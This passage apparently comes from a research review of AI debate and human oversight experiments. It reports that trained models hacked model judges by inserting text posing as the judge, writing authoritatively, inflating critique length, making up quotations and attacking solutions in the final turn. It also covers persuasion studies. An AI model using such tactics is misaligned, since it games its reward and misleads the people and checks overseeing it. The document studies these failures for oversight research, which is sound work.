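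When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut that to 1.2%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, and had failed because it anchored on the answer it was shown. A lay judge asked about quantum computing has no answer to commit to, so this remedy can't replace debate when the judge is weaker than the debaters.

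### Early training runs with two sides

Debate is supposed to discourage misleading answers by rewarding an opponent for exposing them. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt to train models this way. Versions of Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, each writing one argument without seeing the other side's. The more strongly the judge preferred a debater's answer, the more reward that debater received.

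Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained the same way but without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably learned to evaluate arguments better. Stronger debaters did not clearly make any given judge more accurate. Verdicts were worse when one debater was stronger than the other, which is a reason to use two copies of one model.

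*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, was the first study to find that training debaters helps the judge. It also used stories hidden from the judge. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from two earlier debate studies. At each turn the debater drafted two speeches, the debate continued from each, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

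The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting version. Judges were four percentage points more accurate when both sides used the fully trained version (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge with no opponent. The judge sided with it more often as training went on, from 36% of the time to 50%, but became no more accurate.

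To find out why debate did better, they had the judge read the consultants' arguments in two further ways.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. The other two points cover everything else about debate, including the debaters' replies to each other. The researchers found little sign that these replies affected the verdicts.

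Having an opponent seems to have mattered more for what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had at the start. The consultant quoted less over training, though this trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. A debater that repeats itself looks bad next to an opponent with new evidence, but a consultant has no opponent to be compared with.

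These gains were small and came from tasks where the debaters could help just by quoting the right passage. Neither study showed what happens when a model trains long enough to run out of honest ways to impress a fixed judge.

### Debate against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, tested debate with models trained to win the judge's verdict. The problems came from competition mathematics, and the debaters and judge could all see the same material. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters.

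1. The generator, Alice, writes a solution.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1 - r$. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25.

The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems alone. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the comparison runs, the same judge scored Alice's solutions without any input from Bob. Another run rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, to show what training could achieve with a perfect judge. All the other runs used the correct answers only to measure results.

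They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the counts of four outcomes: right answers accepted ($a$), wrong answers rejected ($b$), wrong answers accepted ($c$) and right answers rejected ($d$).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose Alice gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A judge who accepts 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones is correct 84% of the time and has an MCC of 0.61. If Alice then learns to make her wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 690 right answers and 270 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 72%, but MCC drops to 0.20 because acceptance is now only weakly related to whether an answer is right. The share of answers accepted has risen from 72%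 to 96%, so anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

This is roughly what happened without Bob. Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice learned to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. About 90% of Alice's solutions included the impersonation by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

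With Bob, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the gain from having the correct answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

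The 45% is imprecise because both differences are small and the bottom row comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The researchers also counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak in accuracy. On a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. Staying near peak accuracy then matters more than peaking two points higher.

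Some of this stability may come from gentler training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. However, later versions of Alice and Bob had largely stopped improving on earlier ones after about 40% of the run, and the judge's performance held up after that. A comparison run with equally gentle training and no critic would help show how much of the stability comes from the training and how much from the critic.

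### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer work through most problems itself, which made it more like a lay judge. Alice alone quickly hacked this judge, and even with Bob's critique it did much worse than the ordinary judge had.

Letting Alice rebut Bob's critique made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had been with only the solution and critique. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the extra turn. Elasky and colleagues had found little use for rebuttals in debates between untrained models, so the value of a rebuttal may depend on both training and how much help the judge needs.

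The transcripts were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, Bob often made up quotations or accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge focused more on the mathematics after her reply, but neither debater patiently narrowed the dispute to one checkable step.

A critic can recognize correct solutions and still struggle to convince a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. He learned much more slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect the judge was too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

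### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob was supposed to stop Alice from exploiting the judge, but he had the same incentive to exploit it. In preliminary runs with no length limit, he took advantage of the judge's preference for long arguments by writing longer and longer critiques, and he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers restored the balance by penalizing text that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

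Some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can prevent a full explanation. Someone also has to notice the problem before imposing a limit. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy collapse because they had the answers, but a developer without them would have to find the problem by reading transcripts.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in a similar experiment, described in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy on mathematics problems rose during training, and its final accuracy with debate was between the results of training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers, as the researchers had predicted.

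But the judge got worse. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it began by agreeing with the proposer and attacked the solution only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, the same thing happened more slowly.

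The proposer could improve while the judge deteriorated because training compares several solutions to the same problem, and it only needs right solutions to receive more reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded, so training still pushes the proposer toward solving the problem. The learning signal disappears only when the two rates are equal.

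Whether a dishonest critic matters therefore depends on what developers keep from the debate. In the plan that Kenton and colleagues describe, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a determined attorney who argues against every solution, sound or not, and they accept that he may lie. On this view, a judge that rejects too many right answers is merely strict. This defence does not work for someone who wants to use the verdict itself, for example to decide whether to trust a particular answer from a deployed system.

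Another difficulty with ignoring Bob's conduct is that one model plays both parts, so the deployed model has also practised his bluffing. Kenton and colleagues' main argument for debate is that rewarding bad behaviour in training can make a model worse in general. They haven't yet tested whether playing Bob has this effect, and they list effects on deception among the questions for later work.

Wells and colleagues trace the problem to the rules of their game, in which the critic speaks last and benefits whenever the judge rejects a solution. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these changes would work or just lead to subtler tricks. Their results come from one random seed on one set of problems, and they put more effort into the prompts for debate than into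 those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these easier problems, which left less for training to improve. The evidence that debate raised accuracy is therefore weaker here than the evidence that the critic hacked the judge, which is directly visible in the transcripts.

### Whether the critic needs training

An untrained critic might be preferable, given the trouble a trained one causes. *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (Gould et al., Arcadia Alignment, 2026) examined this without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The researchers then calculated the effect of best-of-$n$ selection, in which each side keeps whichever of $n$ drafts the judge likes best. Khan and colleagues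 had used this method for their strongest debater.

This selection imitates the pressure of training, and researchers can adjust it separately for each side. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best) by the judge's score, the chance of choosing the one with rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n$$

With $n = 10$, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time instead of 2%, and one of its top five comes up 65% of the time.

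On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, so even this mild optimization exploited the judge's mistakes. With a critique added, selection made the solutions more accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean, a proof checker. On the proofs, giving the solver more time to think helped more than a debate.

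Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In preliminary runs, Alice trained against a frozen critic did no better than Alice trained with no critic, so they consider it essential for Bob to learn alongside her. The two findings may be compatible. An untrained critic could be enough for a short run, but in a long one the model can learn what a frozen critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem, just as it exploits a frozen judge. Best-of-$n$ can't reproduce this, because it only chooses among answers the model would already have given and carries nothing from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits, and its 28 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

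### From model judges to people

None of these debate experiments took its rewards directly from people, partly because human judging would take too long. A 100-step run by Wells and colleagues involved about 51,000 debates. At five minutes per verdict, people would need more than 4,000 hours to judge them, while the whole run with a model judge cost around $250. Researchers therefore have to use the behaviour of models to infer how human judges would fare.

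Some evidence suggests that what persuades model judges also persuades people. Wen and colleagues trained their models with automatic stand-ins for the human raters, but between 71% and 90% of the raters still made more mistakes after the training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that such training can either help or hurt human judges. They trained a large OpenAI model to write mathematics solutions for a small model to check. In one role, the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in the other, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, they also trained the small model using the correct answers. As training progressed, people checking the solutions under time pressure became better at recognising the correct ones and worse at catching the incorrect ones.

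Other tricks probably won't work on people. Few would accept a solution because it contained a passage written to look like their own verdict. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether their models' gains transferred to another judge, GPT-4o, which had not been trained on debates. The two judges ranked the debaters almost identically (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less on the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned to persuade one particular judge, and the debaters to persuade judges more generally. This makes debate training look better if the judges are sound, but a misleading argument that survives debate training may also be more likely to work on people.

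Experiments with model judges are good evidence that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as models are trained to win its verdict, and that a critic can slow this down. They provide little evidence of how fast this would happen with human judges. A frozen model can be fooled by the same trick as easily on the thousandth debate as on the first, whereas a person might notice that the critic calls every solution catastrophic. But people also get tired, and in a large pool each rater may see too few debates to recognise a pattern. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, so the failures might be different when people judge a superhuman system.

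They expect older models to judge future debates anyway, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules. Wells and colleagues similarly suggest using the most capable models available as judges, after training them to match people on the small questions that people can settle. Human judgement would then be needed less often, but at more important points. Wen and colleagues warn that audits have the same weakness as ratings, because a misleading answer can also mislead a developer who spot-checks it. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had caught deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance on the flaws that ordinary training had produced.

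A more direct test would be to save debates from the beginning and end of a training run and ask lay judges to decide both sets, which would not require people to supply any rewards. If people's accuracy fell along with the model judge's, the model judge would give useful early warning of what will mislead people. If people's accuracy held steady, the critic's capital letters and invented quotations would be mostly a problem for model judges.

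## Non-experts judging AI answers without a debate

Debate would be unnecessary if people could check an AI's answers themselves. Researchers have tested how well non-experts do this on law, medicine, science and other subjects, sometimes with help from the AI but usually with no opponent to expose its mistakes. People caught some errors, but they seldom scored higher than they would have by accepting all the AI's answers.

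### What people can work out alone

David Rein and others published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so that a search engine wouldn't be enough to answer them. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, PhD-level experts in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. The non-experts had 30 minutes or more, according to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results. They weren't typical lay judges, because they were doctoral candidates in other fields, as From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* points out.

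Guessing alone scores 25%, so 34% is lower than it looks. If someone knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, then

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% to knowing 53%. These very capable non-experts therefore found the answer to about one question in eight with half an hour of searching.

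Developers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because the leading scores have stopped being informative. LabIndex, an online guide to benchmarks, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that flawed questions limit the achievable score to about 95%. It also reports that experts score 81.3% on the Diamond subset. People often compare models' Diamond scores with experts' 65% on the full set, which exaggerates the models' lead over experts, though their lead over non-experts is very large on any comparison.

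Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested lay people recruited online. On 88 Diamond questions, individuals scored 38.3% and majority votes 44.3%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The margin of error is around ten points with so few questions, so these scores don't show that lay people do better than doctoral candidates.

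Non-experts can't check an AI's answers to questions like these by solving the problems themselves. But checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding one, and they can also question the AI about it.

### Questioning the model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others ran an early sandwiching experiment. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model alone. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories that participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and the researchers suggested that these tactics had helped.

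Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. Conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 when the answer was wrong (p = 0.013). People did best when they asked the model nothing. They did worse if they cleared the conversation and started again, which is one way to cross-examine a model. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

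Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and taken the model's word on the rest. To see how well this can work, suppose that a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and that the model is right with probability $m$, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score

$$k + (1-k)m = m + k(1-m)$$

If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% right, the pair scores 79%, which is better than either alone, even though the person has never found a flaw in anything the model wrote. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person adds only 1.5 points. If the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, the person adds nothing.

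The transcripts can't prove that this happened. Difficult questions probably led to longer conversations, so questioning the model may have helped even though the longest conversations often ended badly. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy probably contributed to the gains. The strategy can't explain the gains on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories beforehand and conversation length wasn't significantly related to accuracy. There, people could search the text themselves, as an overseer could with a source document at hand.

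### Seeing the case for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which people's own knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

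Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation. This is close to a debate with one round and no replies.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model's direct answers | 75% |

Participants' overall final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's (p = .007), so they would have done better by copying its answers. The planned tests showed no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

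The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who had read both sides were then more accurate than the rest (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the model was right. Readers of both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. With their average shift, someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer would end at about 74%, compared with 83% for people who only had the conversation. Kenton and colleagues' model judges had also caught more wrong answers when they were given both sides, but had rejected more right ones. People may be able to avoid rejecting more right answers, though this comparison was not planned and needs repeating.

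The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the questions, one per person, but participants still got 72 of them right. The researchers read all 72 conversations.

- In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation after all.
- In 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently selected the opposite of what they meant.
- In the other 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from what it wrote, or did both.

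Careful questioning corrected about a fifth of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, largely because the model contradicted itself. A more capable model would do so less often, and one that was consistently mistaken or consistently lying might leave the questioner no contradictions to find.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up, which is an unrealistic restriction for an overseer. The team removed it in their main study, for which they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave their initial view, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 36 of the 48 questions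 correctly.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, if GPT-4 had translated a sentence into Lojban, one question might be what a particular verb means exactly.

People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers also scored 73%, so the AI's answer and a researcher's own work led to about the same accuracy, and having both did not improve on having one.

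The scores of the ten unaided researchers varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among those who saw only the AI's answer. Two unaided researchers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

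More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This included participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant who couldn't follow a legal question sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should then believe the AI with probability

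$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

But that person should also reject the 30% of wrong answers that the research exposes, which would lower their average confidence in wrong answers from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment, that average rose. Either people searched in a way that favoured the AI's answer, or the sources they found tended to support its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation, and the participants' accounts fit it.

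The research questions were also not very good. Experts in each subject judged that only 39% of the questions accompanying the AI's 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. People who followed the unhelpful questions spent their time confirming things that the AI had got right.

Neither experiment tested a full debate. Debate has beaten ordinary consultancy with human judges, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a frontier model.

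They also worry about judges who never consult the AI but can guess what it would say. Someone judging whether a powerful system is safe may expect the system to say it is, and may be inclined to believe that answer because the system is usually right about other things. Showing judges the AI's answer before a debate starts would test whether debate can overcome this inclination.

### Written critiques

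A critique gives people more direct help than a list of research questions, because it names a supposed flaw. In 2022, William Saunders and others at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI did similar work on code with a model called CriticGPT.

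Strengthening human oversight with critiques may be harder than these results suggest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT also faced a trade-off between finding every flaw and not inventing any. A person who could reliably tell real flaws from invented ones would remove that trade-off, but a lay judge may lack that skill.

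Later work has found problems with the critics too. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to win a judge's verdict, it learned to attack sound solutions as well as faulty ones. Critiques from the untrained or honestly trained models of 2022 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what a critic would write after long training against human raters.

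### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI's help are useful and which mislead people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Carefully chosen human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

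The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's majority votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers call this *hybridization*. It works only if the AI's confidence predicts where it fails and people don't fail in the same places.

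They then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of people working on the uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
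| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more when they were right, but lowered it enough when they were wrong to cancel the gain. Adding the AI's stated confidence didn't prevent this, even though it was fairly accurate and the AI was unsure about all of these sentences.

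The last row is a small test of debate. Presenting both sides stopped people from relying too much on the AI but didn't improve their judgments. People who saw only the quotations did significantly better (p = .003). Parrish and colleagues found much the same in 2022. The fact-checker's arguments were single statements without replies, and nobody had trained the AI to argue, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates. Still, it suggests that anyone testing debate on people should include a group that sees only the evidence.

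When raters saw quotations, their majority votes on the 280 uncertain sentences were 84.5% accurate, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the raters came from the same pool throughout and the researchers compared assisted raters with unassisted ones from an earlier round. By the last round, unassisted raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the system reached 90.3% without assisting them. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made practised raters worse (p = .004).

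The improvement with practice is good news for human oversight, because most of the experiments with lay judges tested people who were new to the task. It also means that help that works for beginners needs to be tested again a few months later.

### Beyond fact-checking

Fact-checking suits this approach because a quotation is often enough to decide whether a claim is true. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat the success on harder and more varied tasks, with more than 420 participants and GPT-5-mini as the AI.

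| Task | One person | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need web searches | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Hard QuALITY questions | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting a hidden agenda in a conversation | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |

People beat the AI only on the last task, by one conversation out of 60. Across all the tasks in the main analysis, majority votes were right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

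The gain could have been larger. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so an overseer who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence didn't show which questions those were. On the tasks that involved deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious problem for the approach, because deception is what an overseer would most want people to catch.

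The researchers also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right (p = .006), but their 5.3-point improvement when it was wrong was not statistically significant (p = .213).

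Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study, where people did worse with a wrong verdict than with no help. Here they did no worse than with no help, and the sample of 122 questions was too small to rule out a useful gain. But people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, so offering two answers is not enough to make people compare them properly. Randomising the order would at least stop the AI's top-ranked answer from always benefiting from being shown first.

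In another version, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This seemed to help with web searches, stories and Humanity's Last Exam, though each result comes from only a handful of questions. It didn't help with detecting deception. When a chatbot might have been manipulating someone in a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Debate also breaks a large question into smaller ones, so it could fail in the same way if neither debater raises the issue that matters.

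### Persuasion and error

The AIs in these experiments were mostly trying to give correct answers. An AI trying to persuade people could be harder to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

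| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, unless the AI had to write roughly as briefly and slowly as they did.

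The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation, or 12 under the limits on length and speed. The number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. This supports the word limits that debate experiments usually impose. But two AI debaters would have equal limits, so the number of claims alone wouldn't favour the liar.

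These shifts don't show how often an AI could lead people to wrong answers, because a policy proposal has no correct answer to check against. Someone whose rating of a housing policy moves from 40 to 53 may have been misled, or may have learned something relevant and weighed it against their own values. A technical question does have a correct answer, so persuasion makes people more accurate if the adviser is right and misleads them only if the adviser is wrong. People may also resist persuasion more on politics, where they have loyalties, than on Lojban grammar, where they have no reason to prefer either answer.

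One finding does apply to technical questions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and found that the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. There was no opponent to challenge the claims, as there would be in a debate.

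Researchers need questions with known answers to measure persuasion into error directly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two options per question. Quiz takers earned money for right answers and chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

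| Persuader | Followed when steering towards the right answer | Followed when steering towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Claude was more persuasive than people whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but quiz takers still rejected more than half of its false answers. People in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 did worse. They ended up with the wrong answer on 120 (62%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, although nobody had told it to mislead them. The experiments differ in many ways, but the subject matter probably explains much of the gap, since most people know some trivia and very few know the law of evidence or any Lojban.

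Quiz takers also had an unusual chance to learn that their adviser was unreliable. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues link this to people discovering that it couldn't be trusted. Overseers of an AI that is right 95% of the time would see far fewer signs of unreliability, so their trust would probably grow instead. Developers could counter this by mixing known false answers into the overseers' work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.
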